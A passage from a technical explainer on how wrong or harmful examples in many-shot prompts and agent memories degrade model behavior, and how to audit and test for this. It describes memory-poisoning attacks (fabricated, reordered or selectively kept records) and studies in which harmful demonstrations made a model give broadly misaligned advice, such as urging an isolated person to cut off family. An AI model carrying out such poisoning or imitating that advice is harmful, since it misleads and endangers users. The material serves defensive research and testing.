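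| What the attacker changes | Genuine records? | Multiple-choice questions | Free-text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored guidance itself | Not applicable | 20.4% to 90.6% | 48.2% to 95.8% |
| Some of the records, by fabricating them | Only in part | 19.1% to 78.5% | 25.2% to 82.9% |
| The context that shows where a lesson applies | Yes | 46.9% to 71.3% | 51.7% to 75.3% |
| Which records the agent keeps | Yes | 52.4% to 84.3% | 66.0% to 91.3% |
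| The order in which it processes them | Yes | 37.1% to 95.1% | 43.2% to 91.1% |

On multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average across the five attacks, at 35.2%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 84.0%. These averages don't rank the models by safety, because each model faced only the questions it could already handle. With clean memory, every model erred on less than 4% of questions.

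The last three rows of the table matter most for anyone who screens a pool one entry at a time. Suppose an agent has rightly skipped a manual check on several small refunds. Every record is true, but guidance based on them alone might lead it to skip the check on large refunds too. In the benchmark's version of this problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved as intended on 99.4% of questions within the context the records covered, but on 26.7% outside it.

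Leaving out records had a similar effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept to the intended behavior on 28.8% of questions with the attacker's selection of records and 96.2% with the full set. Some of that difference may come from the full set having more records to learn from.

The order of the records mattered even without an attacker. On questions the model had handled correctly with clean memory, it behaved as intended 77.5% of the time when the records were shuffled at random and 42.1% of the time when the attacker chose the order. The size of the effect depended on how the agent updated its memory, so a system that rereads the original records might react differently.

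Existing defenses gave only partial protection. With no defense, the five attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash 58.8% of the time on average in the multiple-choice test. A keyword filter made no difference. The best defense, A-MemGuard, lowered the average to 50.6%, mostly by cutting the success rate of the reordering attack from 56.8% to 21.4%. It slightly increased the success rate of attacks that changed which records the agent kept.

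Pan and colleagues set up each kind of interference themselves, so their figures show what would happen if an attacker managed to interfere, not how often one would manage it. The agent also learned from guidance it had written, while a many-shot prompt contains the original examples. The benchmark is thus better evidence about agents that summarize their experience than about a fixed list of demonstrations. It also doesn't cover mistakes that an agent stores when there is no attacker.

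### The same harmful answers as demonstrations and as documents

Some examples do harm beyond their own subject. A model shown examples of reckless financial advice may start giving reckless advice about friendship or moving abroad. This broad misalignment differs from weakened refusals in that the question is harmless and unrelated to the examples.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the harmful text causes this by itself or whether its role in the prompt also matters. Each prompt contained eight harmful answers, either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In one version, the answers appeared as demonstrations, each after the user question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a space for the model's own answer. In the other version, the same eight answers appeared word for word as documents for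 the model to consult, without the user questions.

The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject and followed each set with 64 test questions, producing 640 responses for each subject and format. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored its responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A response counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent text.

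| Subject of the harmful answers | Shown as demonstrations | Shown as documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

All ten sets showed a gap for both subjects, from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. In one response, the model told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. When the prompt presented the same harmful answers as documents, the model reassured the person and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

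Some of the 64 questions involved money, health or physical danger, so they were partly related to the harmful advice. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 35 unrelated questions. The gaps barely shrank, to 27.4 points for finance and 30.0 for sports.

A model's scores may be unreliable, so people also checked a sample of 320 responses. Two annotators labeled each response without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a third resolved the six cases where they disagreed. They found broad misalignment in 31.3% of responses after financial demonstrations and in none after financial documents. For sports, they found it in 26.3% after demonstrations and 1.3% after documents. Another audit, of 80 responses from other parts of the study, confirmed all 14 that Claude had marked as misaligned and found 20 more it had missed. All 20 came from prompts that urged the model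 to continue the harmful pattern, so the published rates for those prompts are probably too low.

### What makes the model continue the pattern

The documents also lacked the user questions, so the two formats differed in more than one way. To find out which difference mattered, Liu and colleagues presented the same financial answers in several formats and collected 128 responses for each.

| Presentation of the same eight financial answers | Broad misalignment |
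|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as case reports about other people | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label told the model not to treat the answers as its own. A request to continue the style made even documents dangerous, but only when their content was harmful. When the researchers replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of almost the same length, the rate stayed at zero with or without the request.

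Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would explain part of this pattern, because a model that obeys a request to imitate harmful text will produce harmful text. Instruction-following is a weaker explanation for the main result, because the model continued the pattern in the demonstrations even though they contained no request to imitate them.

Some models also responded differently depending on where the harmful answers appeared. The researchers placed the answers either in the assistant's own earlier messages or in the output of a software tool, then asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini did so at similar rates in both cases, between 45% and 52%. Grok 4.1 produced misaligned responses 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers appeared as its own messages, but no more than 1.9% of the time when they came from a tool. Merging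 tool outputs and assistant messages into one block of text would remove a distinction that protects Grok.

Harmful documents made answers less safe mainly on the documents' own subject. In a retrieval test where half the collection was harmful, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of financial questions and 2.6% of sports questions when the documents were presented as evidence in the prompt. With instructions to follow the documents' behavior, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect on unrelated questions was weaker and, for the financial documents, not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

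### Marking the block as untrusted evidence

The researchers also tested whether a system message, a high-priority instruction from the builder, could stop the effect. Their prompts asked Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, and some included a false claim of authority. The system message told the model to treat the block as untrusted evidence, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Broad misalignment had ranged from 40.0% to 56.2% without the message, and it fell to zero in all four tests with it. Each test had only 105 responses, so the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

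This is a strong result for a one-message change, but only against those prompts. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the message, or attackers who could change the system message. The message both labeled the source of the text and gave the model a higher-priority instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The builder of a many-shot prompt wants the model to imitate the demonstrations, so a message that tells it to treat them as untrusted evidence may stop it from learning the task. When the study checked whether marked text was still usable, the model could copy a code from a marked block every time. The study didn't test whether a model can still learn a rule from hundreds of marked examples, which is much harder than looking up a fact. The message is better suited to documents, tool outputs and saved records that share the prompt with the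 demonstrations.

### How far the effect extends

Many models showed no gap. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no broadly misaligned responses in either format, but with only 32 responses per format, each model's true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Grok 4.1 showed gaps of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs, while Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of about 6 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. Demonstrations had no consistent effect on Qwen and Mistral models with public weights, even with 128 examples. Most of these models refused or became incoherent instead.

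With one set of financial advice, about 40% of Gemini's coherent responses were misaligned when it saw two to eight demonstrations, compared with 7.8% when it saw 64. Refusals became more common as the prompt grew. The researchers tried only one set of examples at each length, so the particular examples could explain some of the decline. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that harm always grows with the number of harmful examples. A short block of harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary prompt may be worth testing as carefully as a long one.

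Format also appears to matter in fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training examples written as requests for advice caused more broad misalignment than similar content written as code. Changing the format lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Misalignment was also more severe on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and severity. This pattern did not appear when a harmful persona in the prompt made the model misbehave, so it may not be a good reason to test a many-shot prompt first on questions close to its examples.

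Reviewers of an example pool therefore have to check how the prompt will present each entry as well as what the entry contains. A saved conversation with a bad answer is fairly harmless as a record for the model to consult, but much riskier as a demonstration for it to continue. Systems that assemble prompts automatically can turn a record into a demonstration by dropping a heading or pasting a log into the list of examples, even if the text that a reviewer approved stays the same.

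## Controlling errors that a system feeds back to itself

The wrong examples in a prompt can come from the model itself. The model may have labeled its own demonstrations, or its earlier answers may still be in the context window during a long task. An agent may also reread its past tasks, and attackers who poison an agent's memory exploit this deliberately. In each case, a mistake becomes an example that can cause another mistake.

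### A simple model of the loop

An illustrative recurrence shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose a system works in rounds, and the answers from each round become the examples for the next:

next error rate = 2% + *s* × current error rate

The table starts from error-free examples, with which the model's error rate is 2%, and *s* measures how strongly errors carry over from one round to the next. All values are invented for illustration. The error rate settles at 2% / (1 − *s*), which is 4% when *s* = 0.5 and 20% when *s* = 0.9. If *s* is 1 or more, the rate never settles.

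| Round | Error rate when *s* = 0.5 | Error rate when *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 17.6% |
| Settled | 4.0% | 20.0% |

The two systems look similar after two rounds, so a short pilot could miss the stronger loop. Small changes in *s* also matter more when *s* is high. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the settled rate from 20% to 10%, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the rate from 4% to 3.3%.

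Anything that helps a wrong answer become an influential example raises *s*. This includes storing answers without checking them, retrieving old answers that closely match the new question, keeping them in the prompt for a long time, and using a model that follows its examples closely.

### Demonstrations the model labeled itself

Correct labels are expensive, so builders may want the model to write them. *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with long prompts. The first version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), reported experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 16 datasets.

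In the main experiment, each model had 16 correctly labeled examples and a pool of unlabeled inputs. It labeled the pool and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers kept only the examples above the 90th percentile of confidence and added up to 2,000 of them to the original 16.

These demonstrations raised scores by an average of 9.94% over a prompt with only the 16 correct examples. Without the confidence filter, self-labeled demonstrations scored lower than that prompt in 20 of 32 settings. The average gain is somewhat inflated because it uses the best-performing number of demonstrations for each task and no test set had more than 200 questions.

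Scores typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 self-labeled demonstrations for classification and at 100 to 200 for translation, then fell. Scores kept rising past those sizes when the labels were correct, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the fall. Gu and colleagues suspect that accumulating label errors cause it.

It is less clear why more errors should hurt if their share stays the same. The share may have risen. A tenth of the pool was only about 500 examples for classification and 100 for translation, so the largest prompts may have included less confident labels. Or the errors may have been consistent, so that each additional one supported the same wrong rule.

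The main experiment labels the pool only once. A second method, IterPSD, labels the pool in batches and uses its confident answers from each batch as demonstrations for the next. On five classification tasks, it raised the best score by a further 0.5% to 6.8%, but it brought no consistent gain in translation. Feedback can therefore help, because correct answers also become examples, which would lower the 2% in the recurrence.

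When IterPSD filled each batch only with inputs similar to those it had already labeled, the demonstrations became too alike and biased the model's predictions. Gu and colleagues found that at least half of each batch should be chosen for variety.

### An agent's records of past tasks

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of network attack. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and retrieved one to four similar ones for each new task.

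The study compared a fixed memory with three ways of adding to it. The agent stored either every completed task, only those a language model approved, or only those that passed a strict check. The strict check compared each result with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer.

| What the agent stores | EHRAgent accuracy | AgentDriver success rate | CIC-IoT Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
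| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents worse than storing nothing. To find out how much of this came from wrong records, Xiong and colleagues compared each policy on AgentDriver with an error-free version, which used the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's planned path with the true one.

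Every policy did worse than its error-free version at first. The gap then widened when the agent stored everything or relied on the model's approval, as would happen if stored errors led to more errors. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent was doing better than the error-free version. So the true path may not always be the most useful demonstration.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Close matches become more common as a memory grows, so a larger memory can raise *s* even if the share of wrong records stays the same.

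### Rules and summaries drawn from the records

Many agents also turn their records into short rules or summaries. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can then outlast the rule that first contained it. Suppose an agent stores the rule "search every cabinet before using the microwave". It follows the rule on its next task, wastes steps, and saves a record of that task, from which it may later draw the same bad rule. Deleting the original rule would leave both the record and the new rule in place.

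The researchers tested three models on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Over ten rounds, each agent attempted 50 training tasks per round, updated its memory, and then took a separate test with its memory frozen. In one comparison, all the agents wrote guidance for the current task, but some stored it for later tasks and others discarded it. The table gives their success rates on the test.

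| Model and benchmark | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four cases. This doesn't prove that earlier errors had caused new ones, because the guidance could also have done harm by being irrelevant to later tasks. Errors can still feed back after the guidance is discarded, since the agent keeps the records of tasks that the guidance influenced.

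An audit tested more directly whether harmful rules lead to more harmful rules. It flagged a rule if the success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks that retrieved the rule than on tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, it flagged new rules more often if they came from records of tasks in which the agent had seen a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 points. Wang and colleagues treat this only as an association. Difficult tasks may have retrieved certain rules more often, and the audit results don't include the number of rules in each group.

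A small controlled test measured the immediate effect of wrong rules. On 30 tasks that involved using apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong ones. The agent did slightly worse with wrong rules than with none, and it lost the whole benefit of the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues break one pass through the loop into three probabilities: that the agent draws on a record made under a flagged rule, that the new rule is then also flagged, and that the system stores it. Multiplying them gives the chance that one flagged rule leads to another being stored in that pass. Reducing any of the three to zero stops flagged rules from spreading by this route.

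### Earlier answers in a long task

The same problem can arise within a single conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model saw one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

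To find out whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one early error did not make every later turn count as wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The slope of this second decline is an estimate of *s* in the recurrence for this task.

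Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were not more resistant to their own errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but their accuracy fell when it contained mistakes.

Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training behind this mode steers the model toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The models also worked through each turn without referring back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

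The Qwen3 result may not extend to every reasoning model, or to tasks where the model must consult its earlier work. The researchers also read published logs of failed agent runs and estimated that errors resembling self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They note that judging individual steps in such logs is subjective.

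In an October 2026 follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval tested the effect of a single wrong value. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger over 400 steps. At each step, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, among other things. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later.

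Unlike in self-conditioning, the mistake persisted without making new ones more likely, because the model kept adding one correctly. Sinha and colleagues scored each step on its own, which would not count the later totals as errors, but someone who needed the right total would still get the wrong one.

Errors can also rise late in a task without any feedback. Serval's model had to recognize codes it had seen before, and its error rate on this part of the task rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The rate also rose among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although only five late errors remained on each of the two computers used. A builder who sees errors increase over a long run should therefore compare that run with one whose history has been corrected before concluding that feedback is the cause.

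### Checking before storing

In the recurrence, a check that stops half of the wrong answers from becoming examples roughly halves *s*. If *s* starts at 0.9, the settled error rate falls from 20% to 3.6% with no improvement in the model itself. If *s* starts at 0.5, the rate falls only from 4% to 2.7%, so checking helps most when *s* is high.

The result depends on the checker. In the agent-memory study, the strict check outperformed the model's approval by 2.7 to 13.9 points, but it needs the right answers, which a working system rarely has. The study of self-labeled demonstrations found a similar difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 42.4% with examples selected by the model's own confidence and 54.5% with examples whose reasoning had reached the known right answer.

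Models tend to share mistakes, so the errors that a model's check misses may be the ones most likely to recur. A check that catches half of all errors may therefore lower *s* by less than half. Evidence from outside the model is safer, such as whether a program passed its tests or a customer reopened a ticket. General filters for pools of examples can also help, but in a loop they have to run every time the system stores something.

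Stored rules need an additional test, because a rule that is right for one task can be wrong for the next. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each new rule before an agent stored it, which raised the agent's success rate on the shopping benchmark from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to the system that normally discards its guidance, that system's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They give no margin of error for either result. Still, a reviewer's approval doesn't show that a rule is better than no rule, so it is worth running the agent with and without the rules.

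### Deleting records

Cleaning a memory once lowers the error rate only temporarily if the loop stays the same. In the example with *s* = 0.9, removing every error would bring the rate down to 2% in the next round, but it would rise to 13% by the tenth. Deletion lowers *s* only if it is routine.

Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had led to poor results. Once an agent had used a record more than a set number of times, the system averaged the scores from those tasks and deleted the record if the average was too low. The same checker decided what to store and what to delete.

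| Agent | Strict check, no deletion | Strict check, with deletion | Model's check, no deletion | Model's check, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| AgentDriver | 50.9% | 51.8% | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the checker was reliable. With the less reliable checker, it made two of them worse, probably because the checker sometimes misjudged results and removed good records. A builder with only a weak checker may do better to delete records that the agent seldom retrieves. This made little difference to performance in most cases, and with the strict check it cut AgentDriver's memory from 1,178 records to 467 at the same success rate. However, it won't remove a wrong record that the agent retrieves often.

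A builder who deletes a bad rule should also delete anything the agent derived from it. To allow this, the system can log which stored items were in the prompt whenever it creates a new one. The builder can then trace which records and later rules the bad rule may have influenced, and review or remove them.

### Limiting the history shown

A system can also keep old answers out of the prompt. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and it kept the running total correct for longer as that window shrank. A shorter window contains fewer past errors. This works for a running total because the next answer depends only on the previous total and the new number. An agent that needs a customer's instruction from 50 turns ago would lose it.

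Asking the model to check its earlier answers was less effective. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checking used up the context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn also helped only slightly.

Another option is to keep the history but state the correct value next to each new input. When Serval did this after corrupting the count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. In a harder test, irrelevant text before every step made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. Adding a reminder of the correct count before each message eliminated counting errors, while adding neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 runs.

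A single reminder was unreliable. In 15 runs, Serval gave one reminder after the first error. The count then stayed correct for at least five steps in eight runs, but later went wrong again in four of those eight. In five other runs, the reminder had no visible effect. The test does not show how often a reminder is needed, or whether it works for anything more complicated than a count.

The experiment's software always had the correct count, so it could supply a correct reminder. Many systems can do the same for simple values, such as an account balance or the number of files processed, by calculating them in ordinary code instead of reading them from the model's last answer. Ordinary code can't calculate a judgment such as whether a customer's complaint is justified, and a wrong reminder would add another bad example at every step.

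## Testing a prompt with deliberately corrupted examples

Published noise limits come from other models and other tasks, so a builder who needs a figure for a particular prompt has to measure it. The builder can put a known number of errors into the prompt and compare the model's answers with those it gives when every example is correct. An audit of the example pool should come first, because it shows which noise rates are realistic.

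### Auditing the pool

Suppose a builder draws 300 examples from the pool at random and has two people check every answer. They find 9 errors, a rate of 3%. A different 300 would probably give a different figure, so the estimate needs a range. The Wilson interval, which works well when errors are rare, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of examples checked, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, so a 500-shot prompt from this pool would contain between 8 and 28 wrong examples on average. Individual prompts vary around that average. At the upper limit, some would contain as many as 38.

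Narrowing the interval requires checking many examples. If the builder checked 1,200 examples and found 36 errors, the interval would still run from 2.2% to 4.1%. If the builder found no errors in 300 examples, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or about six errors in a 500-shot prompt.

The people who check the examples should also record the type of each error. If six of the nine errors confuse the same two categories, the pool's errors are partly consistent, and the test should include that confusion. If the system retrieves its examples, the sample should come from prompts assembled for real questions, because some examples are retrieved far more often than others.

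An audit of this size offers little protection against planted examples. If an attacker controls 10 of the 10,000 entries in a pool, a random sample of 300 will miss all ten 74% of the time.

### Setting the baselines

The test needs a zero-shot prompt and a clean prompt for comparison. The clean prompt should have the same inputs as the corrupted one, in the same order, with every answer verified. If 3% of the 500 examples are wrong, that means checking all of them and correcting about 15. A builder who skips this step and corrupts a quarter of the examples is comparing a prompt with about 27% wrong answers to one with 3%.

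The clean prompt must be as long as the corrupted one because length alone can change accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lengthened problems with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

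Blank space also affected scores, but the direction depended on the model. On school math problems, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score by 7.0 points and raised Gemini's by 6.2. These models are old, and the inserted text separated each problem from its question, which extra demonstrations don't do, so the size of the effect in a current many-shot prompt has to be measured.

The instructions should also stay the same in every prompt. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examined a reported benefit from adding irrelevant documents to a prompt. The original instructions told the model to return a fixed code when it was uncertain, and Llama 2 often returned it when it should have answered. With one set of rewritten instructions, the apparent benefit disappeared. Demonstrations could also appear to help only because they make up for a badly worded instruction.

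The zero-shot prompt should therefore list the permitted answers and their format. Otherwise, the model may be marked wrong for writing "favorable" instead of "positive", an error the demonstrations would have prevented. The zero-shot score would then be too low and the break-even noise rate too high.

### Choosing the corruptions

Four kinds of corruption cover most of the accidental errors described so far.

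| Corruption | How to make it | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Replace the answer with a different one, chosen at random | Scattered errors |
| Flipped labels | Swap two categories | Consistent errors that are easy to learn |
| One false rule | Give the same wrong answer whenever an input meets a condition, such as mentioning delivery | A misunderstanding about one kind of input |
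| Faulty reasoning | Put wrong steps into the working and keep the right answer | A faulty method that a check of final answers would miss |

For random answers, the replacement must differ from the original, or the true noise rate will be lower than intended.

If the corrupted examples teach a false rule about only one topic, such as delivery, the tester should write a separate set of questions on that topic, for example 200, because a failure there may barely change the overall score. The tester should report the noise rate among the delivery examples as well as for the whole prompt.

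Faulty reasoning usually makes the examples longer, so a fair comparison adds true but irrelevant steps of the same length to the clean prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did in their base-9 experiment.

It also helps to nest the corruptions, so that every example that is wrong at 10% noise is still wrong at 25%. The two prompts then differ only in the additional errors.

### Running three sweeps

A sweep changes one feature of the prompt in steps. The table shows a possible sweep for a 500-shot prompt. The tester would repeat the sweep for each relevant kind of corruption.

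| Sweep | Examples in the prompt | Wrong examples | Noise rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 500 | 0, 25, 50, 125, 250 | 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% | How many errors can this prompt tolerate? |
| Length | 200, 500, 1,000 | 50, 125, 250 | 25% | Does adding examples of the same quality help? |
| Dilution | 250, 500, 1,000 | 125 | 50%, 25%, 12.5% | Do extra correct examples reduce the harm? |

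The noise sweep is the most common test in published work. Qiu and colleagues used it for their altered film reviews, with 100 random selections of which examples to alter. The sweep gives the break-even noise rate but can't separate the effect of the number of wrong examples from the effect of their share.

The length sweep, like Min and colleagues' comparison of prompt lengths, keeps the share of corrupted examples fixed while their number rises. A larger loss in a longer prompt would be hard to interpret, because more correct examples may have raised the clean score, leaving more accuracy to lose.

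The dilution sweep more directly separates the effect of the number of wrong examples from the effect of their share. The tester keeps the same 125 wrong examples in the prompt and adds correct ones. The loss will stay about the same if the harm depends on the number of errors, but will shrink if it depends on their share.

Each prompt in the length and dilution sweeps needs a clean version of the same length, especially if the examples fill more than about a quarter of the context window. In the dilution sweep, the tester should also scatter the new examples among the old ones. Adding them all at the end would move every error farther from the question, which alone might reduce the harm.

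### Moving the errors and redrawing the examples

The most harmful position for errors differs between models, so testing only one arrangement can be misleading. Random placement can be the worst. In the position test by Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B scored 93.1% when the altered examples were scattered at random and 98.9% when they were all at the end.

Jiao and colleagues tested every position in their short prompts, but this is impractical with 500 examples. The tester can instead put the errors at the start, in the middle, at the end and in random positions.

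The tester should also repeat the test with different sets of examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used ten fixed sets of examples at each prompt length, tested each set on the same questions, and reported the average and the spread. Where possible, the sets contained equal numbers of each label, so a change in the mix of labels could not explain the results.

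What the tester should redraw depends on how the finished system chooses its examples. If it will always use the same 500, the tester can keep them and redraw only which ones are corrupted. If it picks new examples at random for each prompt, the tester should redraw both the examples and which ones are corrupted. If it retrieves similar examples, the tester should corrupt the pool and let the system retrieve as usual, because corrupting a fixed prompt would miss any tendency to retrieve the corrupted entries.

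Using the same examples for every question also saves money. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* points out that a system can process a fixed block of examples once and keep the result for later questions. Retrieving different examples for each question loses this saving.

### Measuring the harm

Four measures describe the results: the accuracy loss, the worst case across draws, the break-even noise rate and, for consistent errors, the adoption rate. The accuracy loss is the clean prompt's accuracy minus the corrupted prompt's, in percentage points. The worst case across draws is the largest accuracy loss in any one set of examples. The tester should also calculate the adoption rate for the clean prompt, because some ordinary mistakes will match the false rule by chance.

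*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) used a related measure. It fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and called the slope the sensitivity. In its main setup, accuracy fell by an average of 0.309 points for every point of label correctness lost. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across 17 datasets, so the average is a poor predictor of the slope for any one task. The flattest lines came from tasks that the models could barely do even with correct labels, so a low slope does not always show that a model is robust to wrong labels.

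The same paper also compared the loss with the benefit of the examples:

effect ratio = (clean score − random-label score) / (clean score − zero-shot score)

A ratio of 0.3 means that random labels removed 30% of the benefit. The paper capped the ratio at 1, which hides how far a corrupted prompt's performance falls below zero-shot performance. The ratio is also not meaningful when the clean examples provide no benefit.

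### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier with five categories uses a 500-shot prompt, and the tester corrupts the prompt with a false rule that changes every category. The scores are averages over ten draws, each tested on the same 1,000 questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Loss against clean | Difference from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71% | Not applicable | 0 |
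| Clean | 84% | 0 | +13 |
| 25% noise | 80% | 4 | +9 |
| 50% noise | 68% | 16 | −3 |

Accuracy passes the zero-shot score somewhere between 25% and 50% noise. Linear interpolation, which assumes a straight line between the two measured points, gives

break-even = 25% + 25% × (80 − 71) / (80 − 68) ≈ 44%

Accuracy falls three times as steeply between 25% and 50% noise as between 0% and 25%. A tester who stopped at 25% and extended the line would have estimated a break-even rate of 81% instead of 44%. The 44% is also approximate, because the zero-shot score, measured on 1,000 questions, has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. That alone could put the break-even rate anywhere from 38% to 50%. Testing prompts with 40% and 45% noise would show whether accuracy follows a straight line in that range.

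The audited pool had an error rate of at most about 5.6%, far below the break-even rate. Interpolating between the clean prompt and 25% noise gives an estimated loss of about 0.9 points at a 5.6% error rate. The 5% step in the noise sweep would test this estimate directly.

The adoption rate shows whether the model is learning the false rule. Suppose that in one draw at 25% noise, 110 of the 200 wrong answers follow the rule, an adoption rate of 55%. With the clean prompt, 40 of 160 wrong answers match it, which is the 25% expected by chance. Accuracy has fallen by only 4 points, but the model has clearly begun to pick up the rule.

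These results also give predictions for the dilution sweep:

| Prompt | Noise rate | Expected loss if only the number matters | Expected loss if only the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 wrong examples in 250 | 50% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 125 wrong examples in 500 | 25% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 125 wrong examples in 1,000 | 12.5% | 4 points | 2 points |

The 250-shot prompt is the most informative, because the two predictions differ by 12 points. A result in between would suggest that both matter.

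### Comparing answers question by question

Both prompts answer the same questions, so the tester can compare them one question at a time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this gives a more precise result. For prompts A and B,

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the same questions are easy or hard under both prompts, which is likely when the prompts differ only in some of their examples.

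Suppose that in one draw, 25% noise turns 60 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, for a net loss of 4 points. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the loss is 0.6 to 7.4 points. The paired comparison narrows it to 2.3 to 5.7 points.

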